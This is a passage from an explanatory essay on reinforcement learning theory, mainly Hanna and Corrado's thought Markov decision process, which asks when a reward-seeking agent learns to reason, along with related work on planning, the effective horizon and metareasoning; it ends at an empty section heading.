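# When model-free reinforcement learning is enough for thinking

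## What do "model-free", "planning" and "thinking" mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, improves by trial and error. After acting, the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome, and training makes behaviour that led to high scores more common. Model-free reinforcement learning learns only from these rewards, and its designers give the agent no simulator for testing moves before making them. Model-based methods supply a simulator, or have the agent learn one, and use it to look ahead.

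Some agents trained with model-free reinforcement learning learn to reason before they act, though one might expect such training to produce only reflexes. Language models rewarded for correct final answers, and for using markers to separate their working from the answer, have learned to write long passages of working first. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025. The content of the working earns no reward by itself, and it doesn't change anything in the outside world that would bring a reward closer. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) ask under what conditions an agent that only maximizes reward would reason in this way. The answer depends a good deal on definitions, and researchers use "planning" and "thinking" to mean several different things.

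### A maze with two turns

In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe a rat in a small maze. The rat starts at a junction, S1, and turns left or right. Left leads to a second junction, S2, and right leads to a third, S3. At either one, the rat turns left or right again and reaches a goal box. The boxes beyond S2 hold rewards of 0 (left) and 4 (right), and those beyond S3 hold 2 (left) and 3 (right). The best route is therefore left, then right.

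The maze is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement learning problem. It has a set of states (here the junctions and boxes), a set of actions (left and right), a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the box holding 4 is worth 4 to a rat about to turn into it from S2, but only 3.6 to a rat at S1.

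A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it keeps following that policy. For a rat that turns at random, S2 has a value of 2 (the average of 0 and 4) and S3 a value of 2.5.

Policy improvement takes an existing policy and picks, in each state, the action that would do best if the agent followed the old policy afterwards. For the random rat, that action is to turn right at both S2 and S3. It is also to turn right at S1, which is wrong in the long run but correct for now, because this rat would waste half its visits to S2 and so does better at S3. Left becomes the better choice at S1 (3.6 against 2.7) only in the second round, once the rat reliably turns right at S2. Policy iteration repeats evaluation and improvement until nothing changes, and Hanna and Corrado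 treat essentially all model-free algorithms as approximate versions of it. As the choice at S1 shows, how good an action is depends on how well the agent already acts afterwards, and this also applies to the action of stopping to think.

The calculation above used the maze's transition rule. A model-free agent has to manage without it, and policy-gradient methods are one way to do so. They write the policy as a function with adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and nudge those parameters in whatever direction raises expected reward. The classic version is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in the late 1980s. Once an episode has ended, it makes the following update for every step t (leaving the discount aside):

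θ ← θ + α · (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) · ∇ ln π(aₜ | sₜ, θ)

Gₜ is the return, the total reward from step t to the end of the episode. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that most increases the probability of repeating action aₜ in state sₜ. Taking the gradient of the logarithm divides by the action's current probability, so that an action is not favored merely because the agent tries it often. The baseline b(sₜ) is usually an estimate of the state's value. Subtracting it makes the updates much less noisy without changing their average. The step size α sets how far the parameters move.

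Suppose the random rat goes left and then right, and finds the 4. At S2 it expected 2, so the surplus is 2. If the policy stores one adjustable preference per turn and α is 0.1, the probability of turning right at S2 rises from 50 to about 55 percent. The left turn at S1 earned no reward itself, but a return of 4 followed it where the rat expected 2.25, so its probability also rises, to about 54 percent. An action that earns no reward can therefore become more common if rewards tend to follow it. The formula never needs a prediction of where a turn leads.

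### Planning over an explicit model

Sutton and Barto define a model as anything an agent can use to predict how the environment will respond to its actions. They define planning as any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) describes what a model adds as "reversible access" to the dynamics. With a model, a game player can try a move, look at the result and go back, which isn't possible in the real game.

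Some planners work in the background. Dyna, an early design by Sutton, learns a model from experience and uses simulated steps to improve the agent's policy in general, not just for its current state. Decision-time planning instead starts from the current state, computes for a while, outputs one action, and repeats the process from the next state.

Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, is the standard example of decision-time planning. It builds a tree of possible futures rooted at the current position, by repeating four steps:

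1. Starting from the root, it follows promising branches down to the edge of the tree, with some allowance for branches it has rarely tried.
2. It usually adds a new position or two at that edge.
3. From there it plays a simulated game to the end with a quick, simple policy.
4. It passes the result back up the path and updates the running average for each move along it.

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the best record, and it starts a new search on its next turn. MuZero runs this search over a model it has learned, whereas its predecessor AlphaZero used the known rules of the game. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) cites MuZero as a typical planning agent.

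In designs like these, the model and the planner are separate, and engineers can replace one without changing the other. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls the model descriptive because it predicts what would follow, and the planner normative because it decides what to do about it. A model alone does not choose actions. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) points out that a model can predict the outcome of a proposed series of actions without showing how to improve the series.

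Suppose the experimenter cuts the reward in the maze's best box from 4 to 1 and puts the rat directly in that box, so that it sees the change. A rat with a model can work out at once that it should now turn right at both S1 and S3, for a reward of 3. A model-free rat has to run the maze again, perhaps many times, before the lower reward changes its choice at the first turn. However, a planner with a wrong model will compute a bad policy. *World Models* (2026), a survey, says that model-free methods avoid errors in multistep prediction but give up the benefits of such predictions.

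### What "model-free" leaves open

"Model-free" describes how people built and trained an agent, not what the trained network contains. REINFORCE strengthens whatever weights led to reward, including any that happen to encode where a pushed box will end up. Such knowledge is an implicit model, which exists in the weights or activations even though nobody designed it as a component. An explicit model is a separate component that a planner can query.

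*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) makes the same distinction. Model-free algorithms have no explicit world model, yet Wijmans and colleagues reported in 2023 that navigation agents had developed something like internal maps. The *World Models* survey draws the line more sharply, claiming that standard model-free learning has no built-in simulator for comparing futures, so such reasoning must come from outside or from rough value estimates. This is a fair description of the design, but it overstates the limits on what training can produce, because a large enough network can in principle learn its own look-ahead procedure. Whether a particular network has done so has to be tested.

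Finding an implicit model in an agent would not settle whether the agent plans. Video-prediction systems model the world in great detail but do not choose actions. An agent might also accurately predict what follows its actions and still act on habit.

### Three senses of thinking

"Thinking" can refer to the arithmetic inside a network, something the agent chooses to do, or a search that a separate program runs. The table compares these three meanings.

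| Sense | What happens | What sets its length |
|---|---|---|
| Computation inside the policy | The network transforms its input, perhaps over several rounds, before it outputs a move | The designer, who fixes the number of rounds |
| Thought actions | The policy picks an action that changes only its own internal state or scratch text | The policy, so reward can train it |
| Search with an explicit model | A planning program queries a predictor about possible futures | Usually a budget of time or simulations |

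The best-studied case of computation inside the policy is a recurrent network called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained it on puzzles in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. The network runs several rounds of computation, called ticks, for each move, and it cannot adjust the number of ticks to the difficulty of the position.

A language model that writes out its working could give its answer at any point instead. Hanna and Corrado use "thinking" only for this case, in which the agent takes an action that brings no reward and doesn't change the environment but leads to better actions later. Their formal model, the thought Markov decision process, adds thought states and thought actions to an ordinary Markov decision process. It gives a principled way to decide when to stop, because thinking delays reward and is worthwhile only if it improves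 later actions enough to make up for the delay. Tree search has no such built-in rule, and Hanna and Corrado note that the general practice is to search for as long as the application allows.

Real systems mix these. In the Thinker architecture, which Chung and colleagues proposed in 2023, a single learned policy chooses both the moves in the real world and the moves to try inside a model. The number of steps inside the model is fixed each time, so the policy learns how to think but not when. A language model performs a fixed amount of internal computation for each word of its working, and the working may read like a search ("try this; no, that fails") though no search program is running. The distinction affects what we can infer from evidence. If a puzzle network refines its plans from tick to tick, we can infer little about whether it would ever choose to pause. A model that chooses to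 write a page of working may or may not be looking ahead as it writes.

### Rival tests for planning

On Sutton and Barto's definition, planning requires a model. Tree search, Dyna and MuZero all plan. An agent that only compares the predicted next states one step ahead also plans, though they call this an almost degenerate case. A rat that acts from a stored table of good turns does not plan, however well it runs the maze. The definition is clear, and it is easy to apply when you can point to the model in the program's code.

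Guez and colleagues object that under Sutton and Barto's definition, whether an agent plans depends on its mechanism and not on the effect. They imagine a deep network trained on examples until it copies a planner almost perfectly, and ask whether a definition should rule it out. The objection is reasonable but perhaps weaker than it seems, because Sutton and Barto count as a model "anything that an agent can use to predict". Knowledge stored in a network's weights might qualify if the network uses it to predict. The main problem is that the definition gives no way to tell whether the network does so.

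Guez and colleagues therefore propose using behaviour to judge whether an agent plans. They argue that a planner should cope with new situations drawn from a space too large to memorize, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time. Their main test bed was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. They tested generalization on levels the network had never seen, including some with more boxes than in training. To test data efficiency, they restricted training to as few as 1,000 levels. To test the use of time, they forced the agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave it more computation on the same picture. The DRC showed all three properties.

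This test is useful because researchers can run it on any agent without examining its internals. But an agent could pass it without planning. A network with many good rules of thumb might generalize well, and a recurrent network might benefit from a pause because information needs several rounds of computation to spread across the board. An agent that does plan can also fail the test. Tree search over a bad model will generalize badly and may not improve with more time. A purely feedforward network has no memory from one step to the next, so it gains nothing from standing still, yet Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in such a network.

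Bush and colleagues use a mechanistic test for planning. An agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions (plans), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They drop the requirement of an explicit model, so the agent can make these predictions by any means.

To check this, researchers first guess which concepts a planner would need. In Sokoban they chose, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. They then train linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to try to predict these directions from the network's internal activity. If the probes succeed, the researchers watch how the decoded plan develops from tick to tick and whether the network abandons bad routes. Finally, they alter the activity so that it encodes a different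 plan and see whether the agent carries out that plan. This last step gives the strongest evidence, because a probe alone could pick up information that the network holds but never uses.

The method depends on guessing at the start which concepts a network might use to plan. It would miss a network that planned with concepts nobody had thought of, or that stored its plans in a form a linear probe cannot read. The interventions test directly whether plans influence action, but the evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker and rests more on examples in which it seems to drop a poor route for a better one. The method is also laborious, and each new environment needs its own list of concepts.

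Guez's imaginary copycat network passes the behavioural test more or less by construction, but its status under Sutton and Barto's definition is unclear. Under the mechanistic test, it plans if it copies by building and comparing courses of action internally, but not if it has found a shortcut to the same moves. The mechanistic test seems to give the right answer. It also suggests that decision-time planning without an explicit model is most usefully defined as choosing the present action by forming and evaluating possible future courses of action. Behaviour is then evidence of planning, sometimes good evidence, but does not define it.

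### Fast and slow

Many writers map this distinction onto dual-process theory, which Daniel Kahneman made popular. The theory divides thought into System 1, which is fast and effortless, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, place model-free agents with System 1. They argue that once training ends, the policy is fixed, and choosing an action amounts to looking it up, without reflection. Their interest is partly legal, since offences such as fraud depend on intent. They hold that such an agent can still act with intent, much as people's habitual actions can be intentional without deliberation at the time.

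Experiments on animals give the analogy some support. Sutton and Barto match model-free learning to habit and model-based learning to goal-directed behaviour, and describe a way to tell the two apart. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then took the lever away and made some of the rats ill after they ate pellets. When the lever was returned, it no longer delivered pellets. The rats that had been made ill pressed it less from the start, although pressing had never been followed by illness. The usual interpretation, which not every psychologist accepts, is that they combined their knowledge that the lever brings pellets with their knowledge that pellets are bad. A year later Adams found the same effect in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing, apparently because practice had turned the choice into a habit.

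Ashton and Franklin qualify the analogy, noting that psychologists disagree about whether there are two systems at all and that some slow decisions may involve more processing of the same kind. They also grant that the line between model-free and model-based methods is blurring. The weakest point, though, is the idea of looking up an action. It fits a table of stored turns, but it fits a network much less well when the network runs many rounds of computation before it moves, or writes a page of notes and then reads them. Even if training has stopped and the weights are frozen, the agent's internal state keeps changing between the question and the answer, so a fixed policy can still deliberate if deliberating is part of the policy.

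### Writing text as a decision process

To apply these ideas to language models, we have to describe writing as a series of decisions. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The transition rule adds each new token to the end of the text. If the prompt asks for 17 × 24, the reward is 0 while the model writes, and becomes 1 at the end if the response gives 408 as its answer.

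Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on this process, using a program to check each finished answer, usually in mathematics or coding. REINFORCE-type updates then raise the probability of the tokens in successful responses, in both the working and the answer.

Hanna and Corrado treat tokens that affect the checker's grade as ordinary actions and tokens that the checker discards as thought actions, so the same word can be either, depending on where it appears. "Model-free" also has a slightly odd meaning here, because anyone can predict exactly what the text will look like after the next token. It is harder to predict whether a half-written solution will end in a right answer, and plain RLVR provides no separate predictor of that for a search program to use. If the language model can tell a promising line of working from a hopeless one, it must do so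 with the same weights that it uses to write the next word.

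## Why would a reward-seeking agent take actions that earn nothing?

A thought action earns nothing and delays every later reward. Reward training should therefore eliminate such actions, and Hanna and Corrado prove that, under their assumptions, the best policy takes none. But they also show that training can temporarily favour thinking on the way to that policy. Whether it does depends on policy initialization, meaning what the policy can already do before reward training begins.

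### The thought Markov decision process

Hanna and Corrado start with an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which has environment states S, actions A and a reward function r. They add a set of thought states T, a set of thought actions C, and a rule p_T that gives the next thought state. The policy takes both the environment state s and the thought state τ as input, and at each step it picks one action from A or C.

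If the agent picks an environment action, the environment transitions to its next state, the agent collects the reward, and the thought state τ stays the same. If the agent picks a thought action, τ changes, the environment state s stays the same, and the reward is zero. Both kinds of action take one time step, and the discount applies to both.

If the thought state is fixed at some τ, the policy is an ordinary rule from environment states to actions, which Hanna and Corrado write as π(τ). A policy in a thought MDP is therefore a set of sub-policies, and a thought action switches from one to another. In a language model, τ is the reasoning written so far, and the same network answers the same question differently depending on that reasoning.

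The theory rests on a few assumptions:

- **Thought transitions are deterministic.** The same thought in the same situation always leads to the same thought state. This holds for text, where writing a token simply adds that token.
- **Rewards are never negative.** Otherwise an agent might think just to put off a penalty. (The printed condition is r > 0, which would exclude the paper's own examples, where most steps pay nothing. Hanna and Corrado presumably mean r ≥ 0.)
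- **The agent can reach some positive reward from every state.** In a hopeless state it would have no reason to prefer acting to thinking.
- **The world waits.** The environment does not change while the agent thinks. This is reasonable for board games and for writing text, but not for driving.

They also apply the same discount, γ, to thoughts and environment actions. If a thought takes only 1/k as long as an action, they suggest, its discount could be γ^(1/k) instead. With γ = 0.9 and k = 10, a thought would then reduce the value of the agent's future reward by about 1 percent instead of 10 percent.

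### An optimal policy never thinks

Proposition 4 of the paper is that no optimal policy for a thought MDP takes a thought action. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal policy thinks k times in some state before it acts. Its value there is γᵏ times the value of the situation in which it acts, so it would do better to take that final action immediately.

This argument is missing a step. Environment actions don't change the thought state, so an agent that skips the thoughts makes the right first move but then continues from the old thought state, where its policy may be worse. To fill the gap, let V*(s) be the best value any agent could get from s in the ordinary problem, without thought actions. In the thought MDP, a policy that doesn't depend on τ can achieve V*(s) from every thought state, and no policy can do better, because thoughts only add delay. Thinking once is therefore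 worth at most γV*(s), which is always less than the V*(s) from the best environment action, because V*(s) is positive and γ is below 1.

The proof requires a discount factor γ below 1. If γ = 1, delaying a reward doesn't reduce the return, so an optimal policy may think for any number of steps provided that it eventually acts. This matters for language models because they are often trained on rewards without a discount.

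The proof also assumes that the policy can represent the right action for every state, and it leaves out the computation needed to work out that action. A real network does a limited amount of computation per step, so the result doesn't apply to tasks that no single pass through the network can solve.

### Ten squares and two sub-policies

Hanna and Corrado use a ten-square corridor to show how thinking can arise anyway. The goal is at the right-hand end, the agent has two thought states, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The initial policy always walks left, away from the goal, in thought state τ₀ and always walks right in τ₁. It never takes a thought action in either state.

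Say that entering the goal pays 1, and consider an agent four steps away. In τ₁ its value is 0.9³, or 0.729. In τ₀ it is 0. Policy improvement now looks for the best action in τ₀, assuming that the agent follows the old policy afterwards:

- Walking left is worth 0.
- Walking right is also worth 0, because the agent is still in τ₀ and turns back on the next step.
- Switching to τ₁ is worth 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.656.

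So the agent learns to think even though walking right is the correct move, much as the rat in the maze at first learned the wrong turn. The only exception in the corridor is the square next to the goal, where walking right gives a reward of 1 immediately and thinking first has a value of only 0.9.

In the next round, this exception extends to the square two steps from the goal. From there, the agent can walk right onto a square where the policy already walks to the goal, which is worth 0.9, compared with 0.81 for thinking first. From farther out, walking right only delays thinking by one step. That is worth exactly as much as thinking now, so the agent keeps thinking if ties go to the existing choice. Each round then adds one more square from which the agent walks to the goal without thinking. This fits Hanna and Corrado's report that after four rounds the agent walks directly to the goal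 from nearby squares but still thinks first when it is far away, and that after ten rounds it never thinks.

Here, thinking lets the agent use a good sub-policy it already has, until it learns to do well without switching thought states. If τ₁ had started out as bad as τ₀, the two thought states would have improved at the same rate, switching would never have been worth the delay, and the agent would have learned to walk right without ever thinking.

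### When a thought is worth its delay

Theorem 5 generalizes the example. When policy improvement chooses an action for the situation (s, τ), it compares these two quantities:

environment action a: r(s, a) + γ · E[v_π(s′, τ)]

thought action leading to τ′: γ · v_π(s, τ′)

Here v_π is the value under the old policy, and E averages over the possible next states s′. Suppose the old policy took an environment action in (s, τ), and policy improvement replaces it with a thought. The thought must then be worth more than every environment action, including the one that the old policy took, whose value is v_π(s, τ) by definition. This gives

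v_π(s, τ) < γ · v_π(s, τ′) < v_π(s, τ′).

Policy improvement selects a thought only if the existing policy would already do better from the same environment state with the new thought state. This is the formal sense in which thinking depends on initialization. If changing the thought state τ makes no difference to how well the agent does, the inequality cannot hold.

Suppose the best environment action is worth 0.3, but after one thought the agent could take an action worth 0.8. With γ = 0.9, thinking is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the agent thinks. If a second thought would raise the value of acting from 0.8 to 0.85, thinking again would be worth 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, which is less than the 0.8 available from acting immediately. The agent therefore thinks once and then acts.

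The example shows that the theorem's inequality is necessary but not sufficient. The further thought leads to a better thought state (0.85 rather than 0.8), but the agent doesn't take it because a thought has to raise the value by a factor of more than 1/γ, an increase of about 11 percent here. The agent may also skip a thought because an environment action that the old policy neglected is worth more. If an untried move in the original situation were worth 0.75, policy improvement would choose it over thinking, even though thinking would still lead to a better thought state.

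The agent should therefore stop thinking once the next thought no longer increases the value by enough to make up for the delay. This stopping rule needs no separate budget or timer, because the discount that makes the agent prefer early rewards also determines how much value it loses by delaying them to think. The loss is proportional to the reward. At γ = 0.9, delaying a reward of 0.8 by one step loses 0.08, while delaying a reward of 0.1 loses only 0.01. The rule is also very sensitive to the discount. With γ = 0.99, the second thought in the example would be worth about 0.84, and the agent would take it.

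A thought that is useless by itself can still be worth taking if it leads to a second thought that is valuable. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and acting is worth 0.3 at the start, still 0.3 after one thought, and 0.8 after two. In the first round of policy iteration, the agent does not learn to think at the start, because 0.9 × 0.3 is less than 0.3. But it does learn to think again after one thought, because that is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In the next round, thinking at the start is worth 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.648, so the agent takes both thoughts. Exact policy iteration can therefore build chains of thoughts from the end backwards. An agent that learns from samples has to take the whole chain by chance at least once before it can do the same.

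Corollary 8 covers chains of thoughts. If policy improvement selects a thought leading from τ to τ′ and another leading from τ′ to τ″, then v_π(s, τ″) > v_π(s, τ′) > v_π(s, τ), so each thought increases the value under the old policy π. Hanna and Corrado conclude that a thought action acts as a policy improvement operator on a single state, much as tree search improves a program's choice of move in the current position.

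Thinking has a similar effect to tree search, but the mechanism is different. Tree search can find a good move that the program's quick policy would never have made, whereas a thought in this model only selects a sub-policy that already exists. The theory doesn't explain how that sub-policy became good. It also covers only the thoughts that policy improvement selects. An arbitrary thought may well leave the agent worse off, as switching from τ₁ to τ₀ would in the corridor.

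### Finding reward by chance

The policy iteration described so far uses the exact value of every action. Real agents have to discover rewards by trying actions, and thinking might make that easier or harder. Hanna and Corrado study this with an existing measure of difficulty called the effective horizon.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) wrote *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* to explain why deep reinforcement learning solves some problems quickly and fails at others. They worked out every state and transition of 155 environments, mostly short stretches of video games and small gridworlds. In about two-thirds of them, an agent could act optimally by choosing the action that turns out best when followed by random play.

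GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy), an algorithm by Laidlaw and colleagues, tries every sequence of k actions at each step, follows each with m random playouts, and keeps the first action of the best sequence. With A actions and episodes of T steps, this takes T² · Aᵏ · m steps of experience, which they rewrite as T² · A^H, where H is the effective horizon. The resulting estimates had a rank correlation of 0.81 with how much experience PPO, a popular policy-gradient algorithm, needed in practice, compared with 0.24 for the standard worst-case bound.

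The playouts can come from any starting policy, not just a random one, and H is smaller if that policy finds rewards more often. In a test on 82 of the environments, Laidlaw and colleagues report that H also predicted how much a pretrained starting policy helped PPO. This is independent evidence that initialization matters to model-free learning, whether or not the agent thinks.

For problems in which the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, they prove that

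H ≤ 1 + log_A( log(2T) / p ),

where p is a lower bound on the chance that the starting policy reaches the goal, whatever situation it is in and whatever it does first, so long as the goal is still within reach. Putting this into T² · A^H gives a simpler statement: GORP needs at most T² · A · log(2T) / p steps. If p doubles, the bound halves.

Proposition 7 applies this to a thought MDP with two thought states. Let p₀ be the bound on success for an agent that stays in τ₀, let p₁ be the bound for one that stays in τ₁, and let p_c be the smallest chance that an agent in τ₀ takes the thought that switches it to τ₁. If p_c · p₁ > p₀, thought actions lower the upper bound on the effective horizon.

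Say the agent succeeds 1 percent of the time in τ₀ and 40 percent in τ₁, and switches 10 percent of the time. Then p_c · p₁ is 0.04, four times p₀, and the condition holds. If it switched only 2 percent of the time, the product would be 0.008, and the condition would fail because the agent would have the useful thought too rarely.

The proof in the paper's appendix compares only these success rates, but thought actions also enlarge the set of actions the agent has to explore. Suppose there are four moves, one thought action, and episodes of 20 steps. Without the thought action, the bound is about 590,000 steps of experience. With it, the bound is about 184,000, a threefold improvement instead of the fourfold one expected based on the success rates alone. Lengthening the episode by a step to fit the thought raises this to about 206,000. In general, the bound falls only if the success rate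 grows by a larger factor than the action set. With four moves and four thought actions, a success rate 1.5 times as high would satisfy Proposition 7 but still raise the bound by a third.

H does not reflect the extra experience that added actions require, because it is a logarithm to base A. In the example, adding a useless fifth action would lower the bound on H from 5.3 to 4.7, even though the amount of experience would rise by a quarter. So the proposition is correct as stated, but weaker than it sounds. The problem is milder for language models because they write their working with the same vocabulary as their answers. Their action set therefore stays the same size, though their episodes get much longer.

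Such bounds can also be very loose. For one small gridworld room, Laidlaw and colleagues get H ≤ 8.52 from the formula and H < 1.64 from a more careful calculation, a nearly 2,000-fold difference in the experience required. Lowering an upper bound does not prove that the agent learns faster. The proposition is better read as showing that two quantities matter, how good the agent's hidden sub-policy is and how often the agent switches to it by chance.

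### Handing a language model its partial sums

Theorem 5 suggests a test for language models. For reward training to select thinking, a model should already do better when it has useful intermediate steps in its context. Hanna and Corrado checked this by asking 11 open models to add five four-digit numbers. The models came from the Qwen, Tulu, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters.

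In the "No Thinking" condition, the prompt contained an addition problem followed by an equals sign. In the "Thinking" condition, the prompt also included most of the working. For 5709 + 2890 + 4937 + 6482 + 6850, it included the running totals 8599, 13536 and 20018, leaving only 20018 + 6850 to calculate. Each model received 1,000 prompts of each kind.

Every model did far better with the partial sums. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 5.06 to 96.1 percent correct, and Llama-2-7b from 0 to 48.8 percent. The worst score with the partial sums was 28.5 percent, well above the best score without them, 7.2 percent. Larger models did no better without the partial sums. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct got only 0.9 percent right, less than the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family.

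This is clear evidence that the thought state affects the value, which Theorem 5 requires. But the prompt already contained correct answers to three of the four additions. The experiment therefore measures how much a good thought state helps when the prompt supplies it (p₀ and p₁ in Proposition 7), but not how likely the model is to reach one by itself (p_c). A rough calculation suggests that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would have to produce equally good working at least 5.3 percent of the time (0.0506 divided by 0.961) to meet the condition.

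The low scores hint that models in the "No Thinking" condition didn't write out their own working in response to this particular prompt, though they were free to and could have scored much higher by doing it well. However, a bare equals sign probably leads to an immediate answer, and a different prompt might produce working far more often. There is a large literature on what base models already contain.

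Even a jump in accuracy from 5 to 96 percent does not guarantee that reward training would teach the model to write out partial sums, because the discount matters too. Suppose the partial sums take up 50 tokens, each of which counts as a thought action. At γ = 0.9 per token, the later success would be worth only about 0.005, compared with 0.05 for answering immediately, so the model should give its bad answer right away. At γ = 0.99, the later success would be worth about 0.58, so the model should write out the sums first. The break-even point is around γ = 0.94.

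Hanna and Corrado did not run any reinforcement learning on these models. They predict from their results and the theory that the models are ready for thinking to emerge. The prediction is reasonable, but the experiment tests only one of its preconditions.

### A gridworld with three labels

A second experiment does use reinforcement learning, and it doesn't involve language. The agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid. It can also output the symbol A, B or C, none of which affects the grid. A stands for going to the bottom right corner, B for going to the top left corner, and C for doing both in that order.

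Hanna and Corrado first used behaviour cloning, training a transformer to imitate a demonstrator that wandered between the two corners. At each step the demonstrator had a 25 percent chance of picking A or B afresh, and it then took the shortest route to the matching corner. The network learned to associate each symbol with the behaviour that followed, but it never saw C during this stage. Its input was the whole history of the episode, including its own earlier symbols, so outputting "A" could make it more likely to head for the bottom right.

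Four agents then trained on task C with REINFORCE, earning a reward of 1 for visiting both corners in order and 0 otherwise. Each agent was either pretrained or started from scratch, with or without the ability to output the symbols.

| Starting point | Symbols available | Symbols blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on A and B | Learned fastest | Learned, but much more slowly |
| From scratch | Failed | Failed |

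The left-hand column gives the clearest evidence that initialization matters. Both agents had the same thought actions, but only the pretrained one made progress. The agent that started from scratch had no skills for the symbols to trigger, and it almost never found the reward by wandering.

The top row shows how much the thought actions contribute. Surprisingly, the pretrained agent still learned without them. Hanna and Corrado found that ordinary moves could serve the same purpose. After two or three consecutive steps down, the agent tended to keep heading for the bottom right, much as if it had written "A". Learning was slower because these sequences were harder to discover than a single symbol.

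That finding complicates the theory a little. In the formal model, only thought actions change the thought state. Here the network takes its whole history as input, so moving around the grid also changes its thought state. Thought actions made useful behaviour easier to trigger, but they weren't the only way to do that.

At the start of reward training, thoughts made up about 30 percent of the agent's steps. The share fell as the agent learned, then settled at about 15 percent, or about two thoughts in a successful 14-step episode. One trained agent wrote "A", went to the bottom right, wrote "B", and went to the top left. Most of the useless thoughts had gone, and the remaining ones served a purpose. The share had not reached zero by the end of training, although Proposition 4 implies that it eventually should, and it does in the corridor. The agent may have settled on a good policy that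 uses thoughts and never found the slightly better policy of acting without them.

The setting is tiny, and Hanna and Corrado call it a proof of concept. They chose the symbols, tied each one to a skill, and picked a final task that combines the two skills. The experiment shows that multi-task pretraining plus a way for the agent to prompt itself can be enough for thinking to emerge. It doesn't show how often a robot or a game-playing agent would end up with such a convenient way to call up its own skills.

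### Older ideas about internal actions

Reinforcement learning researchers have long studied agents that act on themselves. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling gave their agents actions that set or clear a memory bit. In one test problem, a cart shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point but can't detect whether it is loaded, so the two situations look identical between those points. With one bit to record which end it visited last, the cart can choose the right direction.

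Peshkin and colleagues' agents also lose a step each time they change the memory, and they suggest fixing this by not discounting memory actions. The memory bit holds information about the past that the agent cannot see in the present, so even a perfect policy needs it. This is a big difference from a thought MDP, where the agent always sees the full environment state and so has nothing to remember. Its thoughts only change how it behaves.

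An agent won't necessarily learn to use such actions just because they are available. *The act of remembering* (2020) describes a test in which two standard algorithms, Q-learning and an actor-critic method, failed to learn to use a single bit of memory consistently. This is partly because the agent can overwrite its memory at any time, regardless of what has happened. Doing so changes what it believes about its situation and makes learning unstable. An untrained agent with thought actions faces much the same problem, which is consistent with the failure of the gridworld agent that started from scratch.

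In another line of research, agents choose between options, which are sub-policies with their own rules for when to stop, such as "walk to the door". In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) penalized their agents by a fixed amount η, called the deliberation cost, each time they switched to a new option, so an agent switches only if the alternative is better by more than η. They also point out that an optimal policy doesn't need options, because it can be built from basic actions alone, but that options are useful to agents with limited time to compute. This closely resembles Proposition 4. In a thought MDP, the penalty for switching comes from the discount, so it grows with the reward at stake, whereas η is the same however important the decision is.

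Metareasoning, or reasoning about what to reason about, comes closest to the question of when to stop. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, describe an agent that has to choose between several actions of unknown value. It can run simulations to learn more about them, at a cost of c each, or it can stop and take the action that looks best. The state is the list of simulation results so far. A strategy that runs N simulations has an expected value of

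E[ −c · N + the highest estimated value when it stops ].

In metareasoning, an optimal agent often does think, because it doesn't know which action is best and can learn something from a simulation. The optimal agent of Proposition 4 already has the right action for every state. The two theories disagree about what counts as "optimal". The metareasoning version seems to better describe any agent with limited knowledge, while the thought MDP better describes what reward does to a policy during training.

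Hay and colleagues also prove a limit on how long an optimal agent thinks on average. Its expected number of simulations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c, the amount each simulation subtracts from the reward. If knowing everything would add 0.2 to the expected reward, and each simulation reduces the reward by 0.01, the agent runs at most 20 on average. It may run many more in a particular case, because the results can keep cancelling out and leave it as undecided as before.

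An agent that runs another simulation only if that simulation would be worth running on its own will stop too early, because it often takes several results to change a decision. The same is true of the earlier example, where two thoughts are useful only together. Policy iteration avoids this problem because the value of a thought state accounts for any further thinking that the agent has learned to do from there.

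### When the world does not wait

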